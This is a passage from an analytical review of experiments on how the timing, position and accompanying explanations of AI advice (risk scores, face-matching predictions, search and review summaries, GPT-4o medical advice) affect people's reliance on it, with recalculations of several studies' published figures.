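Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, varied when people saw a risk tool's prediction. They recruited 531 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to predict whether offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. Everyone first assessed 14 cases without the tool and learned the outcome after each. They then assessed 25 cases with the tool, which was about 66% accurate. One group saw the tool's percentage beside the offender's profile. The other group entered a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction before seeing the tool's percentage, and could then revise both answers.

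If people anchored on the tool, those who saw it from the start should have ended closer to it. They ended further away.

| Estimates | Average distance from the tool's estimate |
|---|---|
| Judgment-first display, before seeing the tool | 18.8 points |
| Simultaneous display | 16.1 points |
| Judgment-first display, after seeing the tool | 13.3 points |

The first row shows roughly how far people's answers were from the tool's without help. Compared with that baseline, answers were about 14% closer to the tool's with simultaneous display and about 29% closer with judgment-first display. The true baseline distance may be slightly larger if participants had learned to imitate the tool in their first answers.

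Fogliato and colleagues state in their abstract that participants did not anchor on the tool. This is compatible with Vaccaro and Waldo's finding because the two teams measured different things. Vaccaro and Waldo changed the value of the score and found that people followed it, whereas Fogliato and colleagues changed when participants saw the tool's output and found no extra influence from seeing it early. Their participants still used the tool, with an average weight of advice of 0.37 in the judgment-first group.

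People may have moved further when the tool came second because of a recency effect, which the belief-adjustment model predicts when people answer after each item. The procedure may also have encouraged revision, since someone who answers a question and then sees a number and the same question again could reasonably conclude that a change is expected. A number shown alone may also attract more attention than one printed beside a profile.

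None of this carried over to the yes-or-no predictions, which differed from the tool's in 34.6% of cases under both displays. Accuracy was 57.4% with simultaneous display and 57.6% with judgment-first display. People in the judgment-first group changed only about one in ten of their yes-or-no answers after seeing the tool's output. Many participants predicted rearrest even when they put its chance well below 50%, so changing the percentage often didn't change the prediction. This probably also explains Vaccaro and Waldo's odd pair of results.

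The published significance level overstates how certain the difference in distance is, because the analysis treated each person's answers as independent of one another. Participants also typically spent only about 10 seconds on a case, so they may have treated a risk score differently from an official who has a full file and a duty to read it.

In a 2019 experiment that Fogliato and colleagues discuss, Green and Chen found that people predicted more accurately when they answered before seeing the tool's output. Fogliato and colleagues found no such gain. Green and Chen's result does not prove that answering first protects people from the tool's influence. If the tool was more accurate than its users, they could have improved because they gave its output more weight when they saw it later. In 2022, Fogliato and another group of co-authors studied whether the person or the AI should go first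 in medical imaging.

### Wrong advice before or after a verdict

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) make the clearest claim that early AI advice does more harm, in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, a risk tool in Catalan prisons whose users confirm or modify its assessment. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. For each case they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

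Each participant answered twice per case. In one step they saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it, and in the other they gave their own verdict of high, medium or low with the rating hidden. Half gave their own verdict first, and the other half saw the AI's rating first. The table shows the third case, in which the AI was wrong. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

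| Third case | Own verdict first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict with the AI off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right verdict with the AI on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI's wrong verdict, AI on the screen | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| "Medium" verdict, AI on the screen | 43.2% | 46.1% |

Agudo and colleagues put most emphasis on the top row, where the gap is about 29 points. But that row compares people who had not yet seen the wrong rating with people who had, so it shows that wrong advice does harm, not whether the harm depends on order. A fairer test compares people's final answers, after both steps. These were right for 43.2% of those who judged first and 36.8% of those who saw the AI first. With about 75 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

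Judging first therefore gave little protection. Of the 49 people who reached the right verdict on their own, at least 17 gave it up after seeing the AI's verdict. The AI mostly caused doubt, with far more people choosing "medium" than adopting its verdict. Counting only people who adopt the wrong answer would therefore miss most of the over-reliance.

In their second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 Spanish speakers nine cases, three of which had a wrong rating. Participants now gave their own verdict on a scale from 0 (innocent) to 100 (guilty), and the researchers dropped the more ambiguous witness statements.

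| Witnesses and AI | Average verdict before seeing the AI | Average verdict after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses suggest innocence, AI wrongly says high | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Witnesses suggest guilt, AI wrongly says low | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Witnesses suggest innocence, AI rightly says low | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Witnesses suggest guilt, AI rightly says high | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong ratings moved the average verdict by 9 or 10 points. Right ratings moved it by 2 to 3.5, which was small enough to be due to chance. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct support helps less than it seems to, while incorrect support is critical. A simpler explanation may be that every rating, right or wrong, pulls people 12% of the way towards the end of the scale it points to. Starting from the verdicts in the middle column, this rule gives 27.9, 70.2, 16.6 and 80.5, each within a point of what participants said.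 Wrong ratings may have produced larger shifts only because the witnesses had made each verdict obvious, so people already stood close to the correct end of the scale and had further to move towards the wrong one.

The order of the steps again made no detectable difference to the verdicts people gave with the AI on the screen. Of those who judged first, 31.3% were right in all three cases where the AI's rating was wrong, against 29.5% of those who saw the AI first. The shares who accepted at least one wrong rating were also close, at 21.1% and 24.2% respectively. The team had expected the required first verdict to work as cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before accepting an AI output. They still recommend that the human decide first and the AI give a second opinion, though their data only weakly support this order. They also recommend that another person or a committee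 settle disagreements.

### Advice on request

More recent work has tested displays that withhold the AI output in some cases. Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments in which people living in Germany judged whether pairs of faces matched. The predictions came from a real face-recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the model could be wrong but not how often.

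The first experiment gave 80 people 160 pairs each, half with the prediction on screen from the start and half with the prediction available at the press of a key. People agreed more with predictions they requested, but this is weak evidence that on-demand display increases agreement, since they chose when to ask. Comparing all the pairs in one half with all those in the other is fairer, because every participant completed both halves and the researchers balanced which pairs appeared in each. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse with on-demand display, since they had often gone without a correct prediction. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, but the AI made too few errors for the experiment to establish this.

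Showing the AI's prediction only on request seems to have worked by limiting how often people saw it, rather than by making them more critical of it. When the AI was wrong, people who had not asked for its prediction did better than people who saw it, but those who had asked did no better than when it was shown by default.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict of match or mismatch. They also saw a similarity rating by default for half of the pairs of faces and could request it for the other half. The researchers derived this rating, a percentage, from the distance the model had calculated between the two faces, and anything above 60% counted as a match. People requested the rating for 12.6% of pairs, more often when the AI's verdict was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). After requesting it, they agreed with the AI less than in the other conditions and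 were less accurate, mainly because they rejected correct verdicts.

Asking thus went with more agreement in one experiment and less in the other. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request a verdict when they can't decide and a similarity rating when they doubt the verdict they have been shown. That is plausible, and a reason for caution about their abstract's claim that on-demand ratings reduced over-reliance, because the claim depends on pairs that participants selected when they were already sceptical. When the researchers compared the two halves in full, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

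### Advice only when the AI disagrees

Participants did not have this choice in the third experiment. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with simultaneous display and 40 with conditional display. With conditional display, they recorded an answer first and saw the AI's prediction only if it differed from their answer. They could then change their answer, and did so 43.6% of the time.

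Each display covered 3,440 decisions, and the AI was wrong in 258 of them. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Simultaneous display | Conditional display |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person accepted the displayed advice | 73 (2.12%) | 31 (0.90%) |
| AI wrong, person had already made the same error, no advice shown | – | 66 (1.92%) |
| All agreement with wrong predictions | 73 (2.12%) | 97 (2.82%) |
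| AI right, person rejected the displayed advice | 192 (5.58%) | 138 (4.01%) |
| Correct final decisions | 3,175 (92.3%) | 3,205 (93.2%) |

In the top row, conditional display more than halves over-reliance. But when a person's first answer matched the AI's error, there was no disagreement to report, so nothing prompted the person to look again. Including these shared errors raises agreement with wrong predictions from 2.12% to 2.82% of decisions.

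The two figures in the top row don't count the same thing. The 73 errors under simultaneous display include those that people would have made without any AI, whereas the table counts such errors under conditional display in the next row. In the recorded first answers, people working alone made the AI's mistake in 66 of the 258 cases. If that figure is used to estimate the unaided errors, simultaneous display added about 7 errors and conditional display added 31. Both numbers are small and the estimate is rough, but Kokje and colleagues found that people were significantly less accurate under conditional display when the AI was wrong. They point out that the result reverses if the shared errors are left out, but this removes the unaided errors from the conditional display count and keeps them in the simultaneous display count.

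When the AI was right, conditional display led to fewer errors than simultaneous display. People's first answers were wrong in 338 of these cases, and seeing the AI disagree led them to correct 200. That left 138 errors, compared with 192 under simultaneous display. Because the AI was right about twelve times as often as it was wrong, this reduction outweighed the extra errors under conditional display when the AI was wrong. Final accuracy was slightly higher with conditional display, and slightly above the AI's own 92.5%, but the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. People were clearly more accurate with either display than without AI.

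The abstract describes under-reliance as the drawback of delayed display, but whether that is correct depends on the denominator. Rejections of correct advice fell from 5.58% to 4.01% of all decisions, but rose from 6% to 41% of the correct advice that people saw. The second comparison is biased against conditional display, which shows correct advice only to people who have just decided the opposite.

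Across all decisions, the AI had more influence when its prediction came after the person's own answer. People's first answers matched the AI's predictions 84.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% for answers given with simultaneous display and 91.3% for those given after conditional display. Fogliato and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a quite different task, which used percentages of rearrest risk.

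These results come from an AI that was more accurate than its users, and the users' first answers were right about 88% of the time. A weaker AI could easily add more errors than it corrects.

### The willingness to say "I don't know"

All the experiments described so far required participants to answer. Outside the laboratory people can often decline, and an AI output may affect that choice too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline by leaving the answer blank or writing that they didn't know.

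The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, so that the language model behind the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always produce a made-up answer. In the first experiment, participants could query the model directly. In the later experiments, they saw wrong answers that the researchers had already collected from the model. In the last three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

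| Experiment | How advice appeared | No stake: without AI, with AI | Stake: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | On request | 36%, 6% | – |
| 1b (310) | On request | 44%, 3% | – |
| 2 (812) | On request | 17%, 1% | 21%, 2% |
| 3 (843) | On request | 32%, 2% | 41%, 8% |
| 4 (853) | Automatically | 35%, 1% | 39%, 7% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. In the fourth experiment, where the AI's advice appeared without people asking for it, those without a financial stake answered 27% of the questions correctly on their own and 7% with the AI. The advice must therefore have also replaced some answers that people would have got right. The researchers measured confidence only in the second experiment, where it rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among people with no financial stake.

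Having money at stake helped a little. Participants requested advice less often and were right more often when they received it. In the fourth experiment, their accuracy with the AI rose from 7% to 14%. At the published rates, participants with a stake and automatic advice still lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, compared with less than 1 cent for those with a stake and no AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the sharp drop in how often people declined to answer can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong by design. But participants had no way to know this. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded 50%, and people in the second experiment who had a stake and access to the AI put their confidence at about 74, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. Their mistake was trusting the AI so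 much, and the experiments don't show whether the same trust would be misplaced with a better model. The team tried three more capable models, which all failed the hardest question but were often right on the other five. The team acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when advice is usually correct.

The fourth experiment was meant to show what happens when people can't avoid the advice, and its results look almost the same as those of the third. This is not very surprising, because participants without a stake in the third experiment requested advice on 5.27 of the 6 questions and so saw most of it anyway. In the face-matching task, people had requested it for only about a quarter of the pairs. Showing advice only on request can limit exposure to wrong advice when people feel able to manage alone, but it offers little protection when they don't.

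In the court cases of Agudo and colleagues, wrong advice pushed many people towards a noncommittal "medium", whereas on the film questions it drew many out of a noncommittal "I don't know". This is probably because the witness statements gave people grounds for a verdict, so a contrary rating created doubt. Many people answering the film questions had nothing to set against the AI's answer. None of the five experiments asked for people's own judgment before showing the AI's answer, so it remains unknown whether someone who had already written "I don't know" would have kept that answer.

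### Anchoring, commitment and effort

Showing the AI output after a person's judgment instead of before it changes several things at once. People read the case without the AI's answer in mind, which removes a possible anchor. They also record their own answer and usually spend longer on the case. An experiment that only compares showing the output alongside the case with showing it after the judgment measures the combined effect of these changes.

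Recording an answer may commit people to it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research showing that people often discount advice more when it is further from their first judgment, but it also cites clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strongly disagreeing at first. In the face-matching experiment, people who correctly gave up a wrong answer were no more confident afterwards than people who ended up wrong, while those who correctly kept their answer were more confident. This is consistent with a reluctance to abandon a recorded answer, but also with people being less sure because an AI has just contradicted them.

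Someone who knows a case well may rightly take an AI estimate very different from their own as a sign that the AI has made a mistake, so giving such an estimate less weight isn't always stubbornness.

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites evidence that people become more certain when advice matches their first judgment. In an ordinary judgment-first display, then, a person who made the same mistake as the AI would see it confirmed and could become more confident in it. A conditional display that hides the AI's output when it agrees with the person would at least remove the explicit confirmation.

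Fogliato and colleagues and Kokje and colleagues both found that the AI had more influence when people gave their own answer first, which suggests that commitment to that answer was not the main effect of answering first. Commitment may still have reduced the AI's influence in their experiments, but recency or the invitation to reconsider may have outweighed it.

The effect of time is just as hard to isolate. In the experiment on rearrest, the judgment-first group spent 14.9 minutes on the 40 cases and the simultaneous group spent 11.4, so the groups differed in effort as well as order. The extra time alone might reduce reliance on the AI. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people with 25 seconds per decision disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people with 10 seconds, and Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's number more weight under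 time pressure.

Researchers often explain such results by saying that people start from the AI's answer and adjust too little. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier tested this explanation in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using more or less random numbers as anchors. In four studies with 898 people, they could not confirm that having less time draws estimates closer to the anchor. The hurried participants in AI experiments may therefore have been doing something other than adjusting too little. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins makes this objection to an experiment on time and anchoring in which adjustment was visible only as disagreement with the AI. A person who agrees may have adjusted too little, or may simply defer to the AI unless there is a clear reason not to. Extra time would increase disagreement in both cases, because it gives people a chance to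 find such a reason.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving three groups equal time. One group would see the AI output with the case, another would study the case silently before seeing the output, and the third would record an answer before seeing it. A difference between the first two groups would come from reading the case with the AI's answer in view. A difference between the silent group and the recording group would come from recording an answer and being prompted to revise it. Researchers could measure the AI's influence in each group by randomising the displayed value. The on-demand trials of Kokje and colleagues come closest to the silent group, since people looked at the faces before asking for the AI output and wrote nothing down, but they chose when to ask.

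## Experiments on where an AI summary sits on a page

AI summaries often appear on the same page as the human-written material they condense. Google's AI Overviews, for example, usually appear above the search results, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites Google's count of more than 2 billion users. The sources may support a different conclusion from the summary, so readers may have to decide how much weight to give each.

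A summary's position on a search page makes some reading orders more likely but doesn't fix the order, because people can start in the middle, skip the summary or scroll back to it. Position also affects whether people notice the summary, and they may take the top spot as a sign that the search engine considers it the best answer. An experiment that shows one item at a time removes most of these other influences.

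### The top or the middle of a search page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary at either the top or the middle of the page. A language model had written it from the same results, with instructions to stress either benefits or harms. Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice on six-point scales, where higher numbers were more favourable.

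| Position of the AI summary | Average attitude, benefits stressed | Average attitude, harms stressed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3.89 | 2.92 | 0.97 |
| Middle | 3.74 | 3.17 | 0.57 |

The average without a summary was 3.43, so both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the expected direction from either position. The gap in the last column measures the summary's influence, just as randomising a displayed risk score measures the score's influence. The gap was 0.40 points wider when the summary was at the top, so a summary in the middle had nearly 60% of the influence of one at the top.

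The effect of position was small. Moving a summary that stressed harms from the middle to the top shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. For summaries that stressed benefits, the shift was 0.10, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two shifts could also easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that position matters only for summaries that stress harms.

Xu and colleagues also report that summaries changed people's intentions and their support for related policies, though on both measures only the summaries that stressed harms differed clearly from no summary. The policy result is hard to interpret because the question asked about support for restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk, and the summaries about harms lowered the score. A lower score would mean people moved towards the summary only if the researchers had reversed the scale.

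Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may pay less attention to position when they consider more consequential questions. But for intentions, the gap between the two kinds of summary was 0.64 at the top and 0.34 in the middle. That difference of 0.30 is only slightly short of significance and not much smaller than the 0.40 for attitudes, so the experiment can't show that position affects attitudes but not intentions. For policy support, the difference was only 0.07.

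The summaries contained only information already in the results, so someone who read the whole page gained no evidence from them. This makes the shift harder to justify than following a risk score, although participants may have assumed that the summary described the evidence fairly. Repetition could also explain the shift, since a page with a summary of benefits presented the benefits twice and the harms once. No group saw a human-written summary, so the experiment can't show that AI authorship mattered.

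To rule out differences in attention, Xu and colleagues point out that reading time did not differ significantly across the five groups. But people without a summary spent an average of 86 seconds on the page, while the averages for the four groups with a summary ranged from 95 to 103. The difference between people without a summary and the four summary groups combined is unlikely to be chance.

The comparison between top and middle avoids these problems because both pages had the same text. Visibility seems to explain little of the difference, since 78% of people with a summary at the top said they had noticed and read it, compared with 73% of those with one in the middle. People also found the summary no more useful or trustworthy at the top, which is some evidence that they did not take the position as an endorsement. The most likely explanation is a primacy effect, with more people reading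 the summary first when it was at the top, but the researchers did not record where people looked.

### Before or after customer reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, controlled the sequence instead. They used the AI summaries that Amazon generates from customer reviews and asked 278 US adults to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other source. Each rating covered their attitude to the product and their likelihood of buying it, both on five-point scales.

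Each person saw the sources in the same order for all four products. The products covered every combination of positive or negative summary with positive or negative reviews. To make the summaries comparable, the researchers rewrote Amazon's text so that, for example, the camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other. The reviews were real, with positive ones taken from buyers who gave four or five stars and negative ones from buyers who gave one or two.

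Wang and colleagues measured each source's effect as

directional influence = (rating after the source − rating before it) × valence

Valence is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. Someone who drops from 4 to 2 after a negative summary scores (2 − 4) × (−1), or 2. Someone who rises from 4 to 5 after the same summary scores −1. Unlike weight of advice, this measure depends partly on how much room a person has left to move on the scale.

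Putting the summary before the reviews increased directional influence by 0.250 points for attitude and 0.221 for purchase intent, on average across the two sources. The summary's own influence rose by 0.503 points for attitude and 0.442 for purchase intent. The averages are about half as large because order made almost no difference to the influence of the reviews, as Wang and colleagues found when they analysed the two sources separately.

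Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, and their influence depended much more on order. The table gives the shift in attitude, calculated from the published coefficients, for someone with an average earlier rating.

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues had expected negative summaries to have more influence because earlier research found this for negative reviews. The rating scale may also have contributed, since a seller's description probably leaves people with a fairly good impression, and a rating of 4 can rise by only one point but fall by three. If negative reviews have already lowered the rating, a negative summary has less room to lower it further. This limit can't fully explain the order effect, though, because reviews that came second faced a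 similar one and kept their influence.

The reviews may have kept their influence because reviews that follow a summary still add details, while a summary that follows the reviews it is supposed to condense offers little new. One review, for example, described a leash that came apart and let the dog run free. The reviews may therefore have influenced people because they were longer and more vivid, not because humans wrote them. In a real shop, a summary usually covers far more than four reviews, so a buyer who ignores it after reading four may be making a mistake.

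When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, although Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. After people read the reviews, 43.2% of attitude ratings stayed the same when the sources agreed, compared with 22.5% when they conflicted. After they read the summary, the figures were 55.0% and 46.2%. People were also less likely to say they had enough information when the sources conflicted (80.6%) than when they agreed (89.3%).

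### Influence on the final rating

Wang and colleagues predicted that final judgments would align more with whichever source came first, and report that the results support this. But directional influence measures only the change immediately after each source. People who saw the summary first then read the reviews, which could have undone the summary's effect. We can roughly estimate from the published coefficients how much of that effect remained.

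When the summary came first, people who saw the positive version and people who saw the negative version differed in attitude by about 1.78 points after reading it. The reviews then closed much of this gap, because people moved further towards reviews that contradicted the summary than towards reviews that agreed with it. The published estimate of this extra movement is 0.672 points, but it includes people who read the reviews first and could not have known that the summary would disagree. Among people who had already seen the summary, the extra movement must have been about twice as large, or 1.34 points, which leaves a final gap of about 0.44 points.

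When the summary came last, the final gap was about 0.77. For purchase intent, the same calculation gives a final gap of 0.43 when the summary came first and 0.76 when it came last. The summary therefore seems, if anything, to have influenced the final rating more when it came last. The difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish a recency effect, but it also doesn't support the claim that the first source anchored the final judgment.

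The two experiments appear to agree that an AI summary has more influence when people see it early, but Xu and colleagues measured attitudes after people had seen the whole page, while Wang and colleagues measured the change at each step. If the final ratings did lean towards recency, this difference in timing could explain the contrast, as the belief-adjustment model implies.

Asking the same question three times might also commit people to an earlier rating or prompt them to revise it, as in a judgment-first display. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* found little or no bias from repeated measurement across six studies. However, repeated questions can change which source has more influence without changing the average effect. Neither experiment included a group that saw the summary and reviews one after the other but gave a rating only at the end. Such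 a group would show how much the repeated questions mattered.

### What people thought had helped them

After each product, participants in the shopping experiment ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. The reviews ranked highest, with an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the summary. People ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases.

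Wang and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate how much AI summaries influence them. If so, warning people to distrust AI may do little, because these participants already said they preferred the reviews. But a source can be helpful without changing a rating. Someone might lower their rating after reading a negative summary, then leave it there after reading four reviews that confirm the summary. They could still reasonably find the reviews more helpful, because the reviews gave them grounds for the lower rating.

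### Mock pages and imaginary purchases

Neither experiment shows how much people's views would change on a real page. Xu and colleagues' search results had invented web addresses and no working links, and participants answered questions about a topic they hadn't chosen, immediately after reading. The researchers also deliberately used summaries that covered only one side of a balanced set of results. A real summary that mentioned both sides would sway people less in either direction, wherever it appeared.

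Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries in the shopping experiment were also more one-sided than most real ones. The division into positive and negative was still imperfect, since the negative summary of the bin bags reported mixed opinions about their durability, and the positive reviews of the leash included one from a buyer whose leash had barely lasted three days. Participants spent no money and were choosing for an imaginary friend, so they had less reason to check the details than real buyers would. Neither experiment can measure over-reliance, because there was no correct answer to compare people's ratings with.

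The shopping experiment also required everyone to see both sources. On a real page, a shopper can stop after reading a summary at the top and never see the reviews that might correct it. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that people engaged less with simulated discussion threads when AI summaries were available. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a field experiment on Google, found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on other websites only when the overviews appeared at the top of the page. Google chose the positions, so some of that difference may come from the kinds of search that put an overview at the top. If position affects whether people read on, an experiment that shows everyone all the material will underestimate the effect of position.

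## Experiments on what is shown beside an AI output

An AI output usually appears alongside other information, such as reasons, a confidence figure, a colleague's opinion, or facts from the file that are unrelated to it. In several experiments, explanations written by language models have strengthened the output's influence, even though such explanations often contain no new evidence. If people simply averaged everything they saw, an addition with no new evidence should weaken that influence.

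### Irrelevant facts beside a score

A direct test of dilution would give some officers a file with an AI score, and others the same file and score plus a few facts that don't help predict rearrest. Half of each group would see a low score and half a high one, so researchers could measure the score's influence with and without the extra facts. None of the experiments below made this comparison, though others may have.

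The closest studies did not involve AI, and their results disagree. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people used a series of clues to judge which of two possibilities was true. Some clues were uninformative because they were equally likely either way. When an uninformative clue took the form of a narrative, people frequently reset their belief to exactly 0.5, as if they had learned nothing from the earlier informative clues. The paper contrasts this with a 2004 study by LaBella and Koehler, in which people who revised their beliefs one item at a time largely ignored neutral evidence. An irrelevant story in a defendant's file might therefore reduce the weight people give an AI score much more than the same fact in a table would.

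*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research for people who design AI explanations, warns that unnecessary details in an explanation dilute the important ones. On this view, three strong reasons for a "high risk" score would be less persuasive if the software added five weak ones. The experiments on explanations below mostly test instead whether an explanation of any kind changes the weight people give the output.

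### Explanations and medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to choose the right drug for each of 15 patients. The students first divided 100 percentage points among five drugs. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model, and divided the points again, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The model was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions without it.

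Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the model's top two choices with a probability for each. Half of each group also saw an explanation.

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall. Khanna and colleagues emphasise the harm, but a hospital using this AI would make fewer errors with explanations than without them. It would therefore do better to show them, unless following a wrong recommendation did much more damage than missing a right one.

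Both the gain and the harm probably arose because students gave explained advice more weight. The researchers calculated how accurate a student would have to think the AI was to justify each change of belief. For explained advice, this implied accuracy was 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. The average was about 86%, well above the AI's true accuracy of 73%. Students trusted wrong advice less than right advice, but still more than the AI's true accuracy justified.

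Khanna and colleagues attribute this to explanations that are equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong, because the model has no information about which of its answers are wrong. That lack of information doesn't quite imply equal persuasiveness, since the model is more likely to be wrong about difficult cases and may also produce weaker arguments for them. Readers may or may not notice the weaker arguments.

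Able students who were suitably unsure of themselves fared worst. Explanations lowered their scores by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and apparently raised them by only 3.6 when it was right, which would leave them slightly worse off overall. These figures are rough because they come from splitting groups of about 64 students into smaller ones.

### Explanations that add no facts

For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online and showed each of them 20 short profiles with a prediction from GPT-4o. Half the predictions were about whether an adult's income was above a threshold, and half were about whether a school student would pass a course. The model wrote its explanations from the features participants could already see in the profile, so it could add general reasoning but no new facts about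 the person.

For each task, one group of 40 saw only the AI's prediction. Three other groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, mildly persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was less certain with mildly persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones.

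People's accuracy did not change detectably. In an unplanned analysis, much of the additional reliance seemed to be on wrong predictions, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't help. About 30% of people were more accurate than the AI with the prediction alone and 31% with a neutral explanation, compared with 22.5% and 24% with the two persuasive versions, but these differences could be due to chance.

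The explanations appeared word by word, and people could answer only after the last word, so they had more time with the profile than people who saw only a prediction. Other experiments have linked extra time to less reliance on AI, so the wait probably doesn't explain why reliance increased.

### Explanations for rejecting an idea

Researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington ran a similar comparison with real proposals. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts screened 48 entries to a 2024 competition on global health equity. Some worked alone, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with reasons.

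*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an early account of the experiment, reports that when the criterion was subjective, screeners followed recommendations with explanations 12 percentage points more often than those without. There was no significant difference for objective criteria. Experts and non-experts behaved alike.

Published accounts of the same experiment differ on whether explained advice was better than no advice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, state that AI recommendations led to better decisions than screening without AI, both with and without explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, explanations increased compliance but did not make decisions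 better than bare recommendations did.

Wright reports that the harm came mainly from wrong recommendations to reject an idea, meaning that an independent expert panel would have let the idea advance. Some of the rejected ideas might have failed anyway, so the experiment shows that explanations moved screeners away from the panel's judgment, but not that they made screeners reject good ideas.

### Support or distraction

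These results are puzzling if people average in an explanation as a separate item. In the earlier example, an officer's baseline of 50 (weight 1) and an AI score of 80 (weight 2) gave an answer of 70. Adding an explanation as a neutral item, worth 50 with a weight of 1, would lower the answer to 65. But an explanation usually argues for the score, so the officer may read it as support. If this doubles the score's weight to 4, the answer rises to 74.

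The officer would also reach 74 if the score kept its weight of 2 and the weight of everything else fell from 1 to 0.5. This could happen if the officer read the explanation instead of the file. Researchers can't distinguish support from distraction using final answers alone, so they also need to record what people look at.

Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) gives some evidence that explanations can distract people. When AI advice on a shift plan came with explanations, people's attention moved from the plan to the explanation. But they didn't accept significantly more of the advice or become more confident in their decisions, so distraction doesn't always increase an output's influence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians' comments suggested that the more detailed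 AI displays had taken their attention away from the patient.

Several experiments suggest that the content of an explanation matters, as we would expect if people read explanations as support. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied lending decisions made with an AI's predictions of default. Participants overrode the AI more often when an explanation revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers, even though its recommendation was the most profitable. An explanation can thus reduce the weight people give an output by showing them a reason to object.

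*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with no AI, with advice alone, or with advice and a correct or incorrect explanation. Incorrect explanations beside correct advice made people perform worse, both during the task and afterwards, when they worked alone. These people seem to have learned false rules from the explanations. If any explanation simply made people follow the advice more, they should have done well while the advice was correct.

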